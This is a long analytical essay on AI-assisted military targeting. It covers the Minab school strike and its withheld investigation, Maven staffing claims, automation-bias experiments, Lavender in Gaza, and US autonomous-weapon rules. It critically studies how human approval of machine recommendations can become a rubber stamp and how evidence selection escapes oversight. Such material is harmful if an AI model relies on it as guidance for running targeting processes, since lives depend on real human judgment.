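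How much checking is feasible depends on the time and means available. A drone crew that will lose sight of a truck in three minutes can't study ten years of satellite images, but the school couldn't move, and pictures of it were publicly available. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of data that was years out of date with a duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch goes further and says the military did not take all feasible precautions, which seems right on the reported facts. The United States had chosen when to begin the war, which weakens any defense based on the pressure of its first hours.

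Under the American reading of the law, commanders meet their duty to distinguish between civilian and military objects if they believed reasonably and in good faith that the target was lawful, even if that belief was false. The dispute is then about whether the belief was reasonable. An officer who saw an entry with no warnings has a better defense than one who dismissed a warning that the entry needed checking.

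Lawyers and investigators disagree more about whether the strike was a war crime. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, generally requires a prosecutor to prove intent and knowledge, and Just Security thinks an error from an outdated database falls well short of this. Human Rights Watch applies a broader test that includes recklessness. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Crust News reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged the failure to correct the old entry to be worse than negligence. The State Department replied that the mission's report wasn't credible.

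Just Security's analysis, published while the military's inquiry was still preliminary, assumed that nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It said commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was wrongly classified. The alerts that CNN later described don't quite meet that condition, because they warned that the intelligence was old, not that the building was a school. But they make it harder to call the strike an innocent mistake, since commanders would have known they were risking lives even without knowing who was in danger.

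A charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. They would still have to tie the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult when one agency kept the entry, an analyst put the correction somewhere else, staff trusted a function that didn't exist, and a commander approved a long list of targets.

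### The unpublished investigation

US rules also require the military to investigate credible allegations of this kind. By March 11, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). Hegseth then announced a command investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April, but CENTCOM has held on to it. On May 19, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

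By early July the military had not ordered the third and final phase of battle damage assessment, which it almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike, Cohen reports. Analysts completed the first two phases within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider mission. An official told CNN that the command investigation was meant to replace this phase, and that the findings needed further study because the failures went back years. CNN's other sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together. One said the Pentagon was "in damage control", after a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites the year before had contradicted President Trump's claims of success.

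According to CNN's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still carrying out strikes could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes. The other entries in the same database were presumably no newer than the school's.

Congress has tried several ways to obtain the report. In March, 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth with questions, including some about the role of AI. In June, senators added a clause to the annual defense bill that would withhold much of his office's travel money until he hands over the unredacted investigation, AP (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) put the share at three-quarters and reported that members of both parties were frustrated. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the complete findings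 and a concrete plan to prevent another such strike. Trump, who first blamed Iran, said in June that "Mistakes are made" but that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. In July, he told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

On October 15 Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. The report had been almost finished for months, and reportedly blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. The elections have passed, but the Department of Defense doesn't appear to have released it. Outsiders still can't check whether the alerts appeared in Maven, who dismissed them, or whether anyone who approved the strike had looked at a recent picture of the building.

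## What do targeteers do when the cell shrinks?

The number of people in a targeting cell and the jobs they do partly determine whether anyone looks at a recent picture of a building before a strike. The best-known claim about staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. In 2024 Probasco reported that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The Iraq cell is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

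### The exercises

Scarlet Dragon began in September 2020 with a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to Shephard Media's *AUSA 2021* (2021). Later that year, soldiers used algorithms to search commercial satellite images, found an inflatable tank on their own base in North Carolina, and sent its position to a Marine missile unit. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that this handover took more than 12 hours at first and less than a minute in later exercises. A 2023 exercise covered at least four states and included NATO allies, according to the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*. The corps now holds three exercises a year, and some of the work has shifted to other problems. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with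 industry partners* (2026) describes how more than 50 companies gathered in August, before the latest exercise, to work on defenses against drones.

Probasco doesn't specify whether the 20 people matched the number of targets, the time per target, the accuracy or some combination. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting, which suggests the comparison was about speed and output. Members of the corps told Breaking Defense (2026) that they couldn't share details because the exercise is classified, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

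An exercise is also much easier than a war in some ways. A mistake about an inflatable tank kills no one, the organizers know where the real targets are, and the staff go home after a few days or weeks. In the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, who works on satellite imagery for the corps, praised Scarlet Dragon for having no "defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom helps people invent things but makes the exercise a poor place to measure how well they work. Engineers from Palantir and other companies also worked beside the soldiers and taught them to use the software, and Probasco doesn't mention whether the 20 include them.

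### Which 2,000 people?

The figure of 2,000 for Iraq is doubtful too. In April 2003, the cell for urgent targets at the US air operations center on the Arabian Peninsula was a 25-person team, according to Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the time. The 2,000 figure fits the whole center, which had 1,966 staff on March 21, 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). Someone probably compared the corps's cell with the center's entire staff, although no source confirms this.

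Those 1,966 people ran an entire air campaign of more than 41,000 flights in 30 days, including refueling, transport and rescue. The 20 soldiers in Scarlet Dragon did not run a whole campaign. But 25 is too low a baseline, because the urgent-target cell consulted planners elsewhere in the center before each attack. The corps's 20 people also had help from companies that built and tested the models. A fair comparison would count the helpers on both sides. If the result were still roughly 25 against 20, Maven would have saved very few staff, though the 20 might have handled many more targets.

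The center's workload in 2003 was modest by current standards. In 30 days, it carried out 156 missions against its most urgent targets and 686 against other dynamic ones, slightly more than one an hour. Of the 156, 102 were against suspected weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found no stockpiles in Iraq, though some of the targets may have been missile launchers that did exist. Another 50 were against Iraqi leaders. Baker writes in *Kill Chain* that Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on leaders, and that none killed the intended person. Matching this cell's efficiency would therefore not ensure that a staff hit the right places.

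### How the claim changed

The defense news site C4ISRNET noted in its report on Probasco's work that the Iraq cell had covered a wide area and many targets. Later accounts tend to drop such qualifications. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes Chad Wahlquist, Palantir's chief architect for Maven, as saying that "normally we would have 2,000 intelligence officers" on targeting and "Now that's 20". His version turns all 2,000 people into intelligence officers, treats one war as the normal case, and makes an exercise result sound like everyday practice. Critics of Maven have inflated the claim as well. Baker writes that the 2,000 handled targeting for the entire theater and that 20 soldiers did the same volume of work.

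Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has claimed a much smaller reduction. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that he said on a podcast that, in a classified study, Palantir's system had cut the staff needed to plan a campaign as large as the Iraq war to a tenth. A tenth of 2,000 is 200 people. Planning a whole operation is a bigger task than handling urgent targets, so both figures could be right, and O'Callaghan thought the system would have improved since the study. But he has good reason to promote Maven, so his more modest claim is worth taking seriously.

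The corps's goal also changes from one account to the next. Probasco describes it as 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour and counts both choosing and dismissing targets, so a staff could meet it without striking anything. Military Times says the goal is for 20 or fewer people to "identify and strike" 1,000 targets an hour. The same article has appeared under two headlines, with "hit" in Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) and "probe" in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Sandboxx presents 1,000 nominations an hour as something Maven can already do.

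### A thousand decisions an hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the time available for each decision depends on how many people share the work.

| Who makes the 1,000 decisions | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| One commander approves every one | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 people, each deciding alone | 72 seconds |
| 20 people spread evenly over six jobs, with every target passing through all six | 12 seconds per job |
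| 2,000 people, each deciding alone | 2 hours |

These are averages, and a good staff wouldn't spread its time evenly. Suppose people dismiss 900 of the 1,000 objects in five seconds each, because they are obviously rocks or empty sheds. The 20 people then have more than 11 minutes of working time for each of the other 100. That is the best case for the goal, and it isn't absurd. It depends on recognizing the easy cases correctly at a glance, however, and a building with an old military label may look like an easy case too. A single commander who approved the remaining 100 would still have only 36 seconds for each. (The next section takes up experiments on whether people in that position judge or defer to the machine.)

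No public source shows that any staff has reached the goal in war. US forces struck an average of about 14 targets an hour in Iran, though they presumably considered and rejected others.

### What became of the old jobs

Imagery analysts now mostly check the software's marks instead of searching for targets. They also supervise the models, and soldiers told Probasco that they had switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling. Some of the old expertise has moved out of the cell. An analyst who knows what a launcher looks like under snow can help only with the images that reach the screen. To help with the others, that knowledge has to reach the people who label training images and maintain the models, many of whom work for contractors.

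Target developers collected evidence about a place and built the file on it. Maven now gathers much of this evidence automatically, and an analyst can validate a detection and nominate it with the same three clicks, so the analyst's and target developer's jobs have partly merged for dynamic targets. That saves a handover but may remove the second person who would have looked at the truck. Target developers are still needed for deliberate targets. CENTCOM's intelligence staff still assemble a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list, according to The Economist.

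Weaponeers decide which munition suits which target. CENTCOM still has them, but when an officer simply accepts Maven's recommended match, whoever set the weights in the ranking has made part of the weaponeer's decision.

The collateral-damage estimator's job already relied heavily on software in 2003. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes a team that used computer models of how a weapon explodes and breaks up, and considered its release distance and direction of attack. If the likely harm was high, the report went up the chain of command, sometimes as far as the defense secretary. Current programs can draw the area of blast and fragments on a map, which staff call a "splat". This part of the job is a calculation, so a computer should do it. But the estimate can be no more accurate than the information about who is inside the splat, which somebody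 has to gather.

Lawyers still review targets, and no public source shows that Maven has taken over their work. Their power was always limited. A former American commander told The Economist that a lawyer explains the consequences of a strike but doesn't forbid it, and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander". The Economist also reports that people still approve each target, except in extreme circumstances such as air defense against many incoming missiles.

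The approving officer's title hasn't changed, but a smaller cell has fewer people who might object. *Kill Chain* cites a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of urgent targeting in 2003, when British officers led some of the shifts. They worked under tighter rules and reconsidered risks before approving a strike, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the British shifts may have had easier targets, but it is some evidence that slower colleagues catch mistakes. Baker goes further and claims that Scarlet Dragon ended disagreements about targeting, but he offers no evidence from inside the exercises, and soldiers who switch off a failing algorithm are still disagreeing with its results.

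### Training and lost skills

The Army is trying to train people as fast as it hands out accounts. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate Maven. Instructors took a week of lessons in February 2026. The Army's staff college for mid-career officers also plans to teach the system, and people who build their own tools in it will have a separate course.

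Eight hours may be enough to learn the menus, but it is very little time to learn when to distrust a detection. In describing the course, Stenson mentions practical use and faster, better-informed decisions but not practice at catching errors. Giving even this short course to all 100,000 users that Harper reported, in classes of 20, would take 5,000 classes. It would make more sense to give much longer training to the few who choose targets.

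Training was already limited under the old system. In 2003, only about 43 percent of the air operations center's staff had received formal training for their work there, and the sergeant in charge of collateral-damage estimation said that on-the-job training was the only schooling available. But on-the-job training works only if people learn from the work. An analyst who sees only the vehicles that a model has marked may never learn what ordinary traffic looks like, which analysts used to learn by watching a road for months.

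Baker makes a broader version of this argument, drawing on Harry Braverman's work on factory labor. He argues that when the thinking moves into the system, the worker becomes an operator who carries out decisions made elsewhere. He has no data showing that this has happened to targeteers, and nobody else seems to have measured it. Any loss of skill could also take years to appear. Some of the 20 people in Scarlet Dragon probably learned targeting without Maven and could tell when its output looked wrong, but their successors may have only the eight-hour course. Baker quotes a warning from a 1998 Air Force targeting guide that if targeteers didn't do the full job, "under trained and ill-experienced groups" would step in.

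### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

Software didn't replace everyone who left. One unnamed official told The Economist that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by 90 percent. That figure has only one source, but it fits other accounts of deep cuts before the strike on the school in Minab. By the war with Iran, CENTCOM's civilian-harm team was down to a third of its earlier size, and the heaviest losses were among people who worked on planning or inside strike cells.

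These specialists track how places change, such as when a military building becomes a school. An officer told The Economist that targeting software tends to be better than a harried analyst at recognizing civilian objects. If so, it could take over part of this work, but no published figures support the officer's claim. Recognizing a school in a picture is also a different task from checking a target list for outdated entries. The official who described the cuts said that more work at the planning stage would leave less reason to worry about "Minabs".

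### Do the remaining people have more time to think?

Supporters of Maven reply that the large staffs of the past did little judging. Drew Cukor estimates that analysis took only 3 percent of their time. If software gathers the data, a few people can do more analysis than a large staff did.

Whether this works depends on the disputed baseline. If 2,000 people spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people who did nothing else would do only a third as much. With O'Callaghan's ratio, 200 people would remain, and they would do more than three times as much analysis as before. If the old cell had 25 members, their analysis added up to less than one full-time job, so 20 people freed from gathering would do more than 25 times as much. Cukor's percentages are also rough, and the remaining staff must spend some of their time checking the models.

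The reply also assumes that armies will spend the saved time on thinking. A European general who has watched the change told The Economist, "We are moving from ten targets a day to 300", and added that the aspiration is 3,000. A staff of 20 working eight hours each would have 16 hours of work available per target at ten targets a day, 32 minutes at 300, and just over three minutes at 3,000.

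## Does a person who approves a recommendation still judge it?

Three minutes may be enough to judge one target but far too short for another, and some officers would approve the same entry even if they had thirty. To judge a target, a person must be able to reach a different conclusion from the one on the screen, and that takes more than time. In the case of the truck beside the wood, the officer needs to see the video and the patrol's report as well as the label "rocket launcher", and must be able to tell launch tubes from irrigation pipes. The officer also needs the power to refuse, so that saying no stops the strike without ending the officer's career.

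Approval requires none of this. It formally allows the strike to go ahead, and a person can give it without looking at anything. One way to tell approval from judgment is to ask whether the officer's answer would have been different if the truck had belonged to a farmer. Records of past approvals can't show this, because an officer who approved a hundred entries out of a hundred may have judged every one, if all of them were sound. To find out, someone has to show people wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

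### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is reliable. Both have probably killed people. In 2003, accidents with the Patriot air defense system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames the accidents partly on the system's faulty identification of aircraft and partly on an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

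In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn tested how some 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy planes by a few features, practiced five times with feedback, and then identified ten more planes in seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

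People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Some of the advice was right and following it was sensible, so this figure doesn't measure automation bias. Many respondents also had good reason to want help, since the average score during practice was 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5.

People with the least AI background had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI may therefore make people more deferential, although the differences are modest. People also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more features. Those rounds always came last, too, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

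In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Adjusted to count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group. The real gap may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer. Cadets probably did so more often, since they had scored 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the comparison group.

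The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, which would make distrust far more common than deference, but this figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, so there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice. The advice should contradict the cadet's first answer in only about half of those, yet the study reports 516 cases. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with cadets who were already right, and to count their unchanged answers as rejections. The counts of people who followed wrong advice don't have this problem, but the study is weak evidence that people distrust algorithms too much.

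Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is a good habit, although in this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why cadets did better. The difference remained after they accounted for practice scores and AI background. But West Point also selects its students, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys, so the study can't show that training caused the difference.

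People deferred much more in simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of children to make them take the decision seriously.

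| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct in the end, when the robot had disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Most of the robot's objections were wrong, because most of the first answers were right. Its agreement was equally uninformative, yet people who kept their answers after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their minds in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 percent of those with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A line of text on a target board may therefore be almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot. More encouragingly, people who had first answered "civilians" were less likely to change their minds than those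 who had answered "enemies".

The most plausible reason these results differ from the cadets' is that the cadets could recheck the evidence. They could look at the wings again, but participants in the drone simulation had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. The comparison is rough because the people, tasks and advisers all differed, but it suggests that an officer who sees only a card may behave more like the drone participants, even after good training.

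None of these experiments is much like a targeting cell. The aircraft study tested members of the public on simple drawings, with no colleagues to consult. The cadets are closer to the people who will do the job, but they are students, and they did the same drawing exercise in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. In all three studies, people also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven analyst starts from a box that the software has already drawn. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

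People may also distrust a machine about one part of a decision and trust it about another. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants often doubted that a computer could give moral advice. One called the system "useful for intel" but didn't particularly trust its advice. In targeting, though, the intelligence often settles the moral question. An officer who would never let a computer decide whether to kill a civilian may still accept its classification of the person as a fighter.

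### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army's Lavender system marks people as suspected members of armed groups. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines phone calls, messaging data, social media connections and frequent moves into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score. Some of these signs are weak evidence in a war, when many civilians move repeatedly and call relatives who may belong to Hamas.

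*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reports anonymous intelligence officers' accounts of how the Lavender system was used after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described personally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., possibly the same person, who said the check took "just a few seconds".

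Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army reserved such strikes for senior operatives and assessed each one thoroughly. Lavender is reported to have identified as many as 37,000 people. Ynetnews reports that the army approved its wide use after a random sample suggested it was right 90 percent of the time, while officers were under constant pressure to supply more targets. At that rate, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would not have been operatives. Checking that a target is male would remove only the women from that group. The Conversation reports that another system alerted the army when marked people returned home, often to their families. A wrong entry could therefore lead to the deaths of a whole household.

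The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that it requires analysts to verify each target independently. It told The Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The IDF also said that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality.

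Both accounts could be partly true, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The army used Lavender to analyze information about suspected operatives, and a spokesman publicly defended that use (UPI, 2024). Opinio Juris notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Nobody outside the army has established how long officers usually spent on a target, how many wrong entries they rejected, or how many strikes relied on the list. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own practice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

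Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only 20 seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. This would be an important correction, but it would also mean that a commander had judged the list as a whole. Accepting a list that is 90 percent accurate is a policy decision, and it doesn't identify which people were listed by mistake.

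If officers really had no duty to examine the evidence, automation bias is the wrong explanation for their approvals. The experiments measure how often people defer to a machine when they are free to judge for themselves. An officer ordered to accept the list may already know that the machine makes mistakes, and better training in its weaknesses wouldn't change the order.

### When the evidence is chosen earlier

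Even an officer with unlimited time and the freedom to refuse must rely on evidence that someone or something else has selected. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this leaves the officer too little to judge when agents based on language models combine data from many sensors and reports into one picture (data fusion).

People want a human in the kill chain to prevent accidents, to have someone to hold responsible, or because they think human dignity requires it. Davidovic argues that a human can serve any of these purposes only if their judgment helps explain why a force struck one target and not another. The main explanations for a strike are the mission's aims and the data that identified the target, and an AI agent can affect both. It breaks a commander's goal into smaller tasks, reorders them as the situation develops, and decides which sensors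 to consult, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when to ask a person.

In one of her examples, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. The agent searches every feed, finds a bit of blue matching the hostage's clothing in footage from three cameras, then picks the most likely truck and gives its reasons. An officer can read those reasons, but the agent may have left out a feed that it discounted because of the light.

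Davidovic compares the officer who approves a recommendation to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. She signed the papers, but the police officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake. Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise such an AI agent in real time without another AI tool, because it processes so much. She thinks testing before deployment is too remote from the outcome, since the agent revises its plans as it works.

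The comparison is persuasive about missing evidence, but the police officer in it is human, so the problem is older than AI. Commanders have always relied on files that their staff selected, as they did before the strike on the school in Minab. When an AI agent assembles the file, there may be no person who chose what went into it. A commander can phone an analyst to ask what the file leaves out, whereas a language model asked the same question may answer from the same incomplete search.

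Davidovic also underrates refusal. If an officer rejects one entry in twenty for good reasons, the people in those entries are alive because of the officer's judgment. Her argument is strongest when the missing evidence would have led the officer to refuse. Her argument is also partly about the future, since she concedes that it's unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents for data fusion.

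Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They describe judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up, and remark that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision." A commander who faces several threats at once might let software launch interceptors at incoming missiles to keep enough judgment for the decisions that need a person. But they say that, by default, a commander shouldn't use a system whose workings nobody can follow, unless it clearly improves matters or doing everything by hand would lead to worse decisions.

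This works well for missiles, since each one requires little judgment and a commander can set the conditions in advance. It is harder with people and buildings because someone first has to recognize which cases are hard. An army may also use the saved time for more targets, as Israel's did if Abraham's sources are right. None of the experiments gave people time that software had saved elsewhere, so they don't test the idea directly.

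Wood and Rebera also argue that people can exercise judgment over the system itself. A skilled operator might get to know a program as an animal handler knows an animal, and sense when it is near its limits without understanding how it works. The soldiers who switched off a failing algorithm during the Scarlet Dragon exercises did something like this.

But this depends on the operator learning when the system was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues gave participants no such feedback. After 12 rounds with a robot that answered at random, the online participants rated its ability 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. A targeting cell may not learn much more from reports that cover only physical damage. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, leaving the operator familiar with an older version.

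Knowing that a system is reliable also can't replace looking at the target. Wood and Rebera mention an old problem in military ethics, whether to shoot an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sun. The law allows an attack, and software may identify him correctly, but some soldiers would hold their fire. An operator who doesn't see the man won't face that choice, even with excellent reasons to trust the software.

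### Who makes each decision

When a person only approves, someone else has usually made the important decisions, often without thinking of them as decisions about a strike.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What the approving officer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| What the software looks for | Developers, through the classes and training data | Notice what the software has no class for, if the officer sees the video |
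| How sure it must be before it marks something | Developers or a commander, once for many targets | Reject a doubtful entry, if the screen shows the doubt |
| Which evidence goes into the file | Earlier staff, or a language model | Ask for the rest |
| Which targets matter most | Whoever set the values or weights | Question the order |
| Whether the target is still what the file says | The last person who checked, perhaps years ago | Ask for a new picture |
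| Whether to spare a lawful target | Often nobody | Refuse |

Human judgment isn't necessarily lost when a decision moves to staff earlier in the process, since they may have studied the target for weeks. Developers can judge whether a model recognizes launchers in general, but they won't see the particular vehicle it flags. Their choices can still be good if they test the model in the right conditions and its users know its limits.

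A decision can go unmade when everyone assumes that a check took place elsewhere, as when staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and commanders bypassed the alerts that did appear. It can also go unmade when one person judges the system and another checks a detail, but neither judges the target. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, someone decided that the list was accurate enough and someone else confirmed that the target was male, but nobody decided whether that particular man was a fighter.

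## Do the US rules on autonomous weapons cover targeting software?

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It probably doesn't cover Maven as staff use it now, because the software doesn't fire weapons and a person formally selects each target. This is an inference from the directive's definitions, since it never mentions targeting platforms. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a defense manufacturing program, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", so the basic approach is about five years older than Project Maven.

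### What the directive covers

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, if they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. It defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

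A weapon can find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Maven does several of these things. Its models find and identify objects, and its target board shows them to an officer.

But the list describes what a weapon system may do without becoming autonomous, so something doesn't become a weapon system just by cueing or prioritizing targets. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", along with unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, mines and cyber capabilities. It relies on the department's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system", and it has no rule for cases in which a gun, a radio link and a program at a distant headquarters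 work together. On the ordinary reading, a detection model is part of a weapon if it is built into a tank's sight but not if it runs on a headquarters server.

If the directive covered targeting software, even as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the department would have to test the software in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt, for example by using camouflage and decoys. The screens would have to be readily understandable to trained operators, and the relevant staff would have to be able to audit the data sources. Someone would have to watch for changes in the surroundings, such as snow, that require new tests. The services would also have to certify that operators have the training to exercise human judgment over the use of force, which takes more than learning the menus in an eight-hour course.

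Autonomous weapons also generally need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before formal development, and from a similar group before fielding. The second group checks that someone is monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could lead to failures. An outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab, seems a good example of such an input.

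These rules don't ban autonomous weapons. The review doesn't apply to certain supervised defenses, such as a system that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. Under last year's defense policy act, the department must report waivers of the directive to Congress, including the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. That requirement doesn't cover targeting software, because a program outside the directive needs no waiver.

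### One recommendation, four recipients

If Maven labels the truck beside the wood a rocket launcher and recommends an attack, how the definitions apply depends on who or what receives the recommendation.

| What happens next | Who or what selects the truck | Probable result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A gunner studies the truck through a sight and fires | The gunner | The software is outside the directive |
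| An officer approves the target, and a drone attacks it | The officer | The drone is semi-autonomous and needs testing but no senior review |
| A drone receives the recommendation directly and attacks | The software | Drone and software together are an autonomous weapon, which needs senior approval |
| The same, but a person watches and can call off the drone | The software | Still autonomous, and needs senior approval unless a defensive exception applies |

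A drone that receives its targets directly from software isn't semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon attacks what an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. The drone's maker therefore couldn't avoid the rule by arguing that the drone attacks only targets it is given. The software company could still argue that its product isn't a weapon. But the Department of Defense also forbids commanders to use or modify an approved weapon in a way that would require senior review unless they have specific approval. A commander who connected an ordinary strike drone directly to Maven's recommendations would therefore need that approval, even if nobody had built a new weapon.

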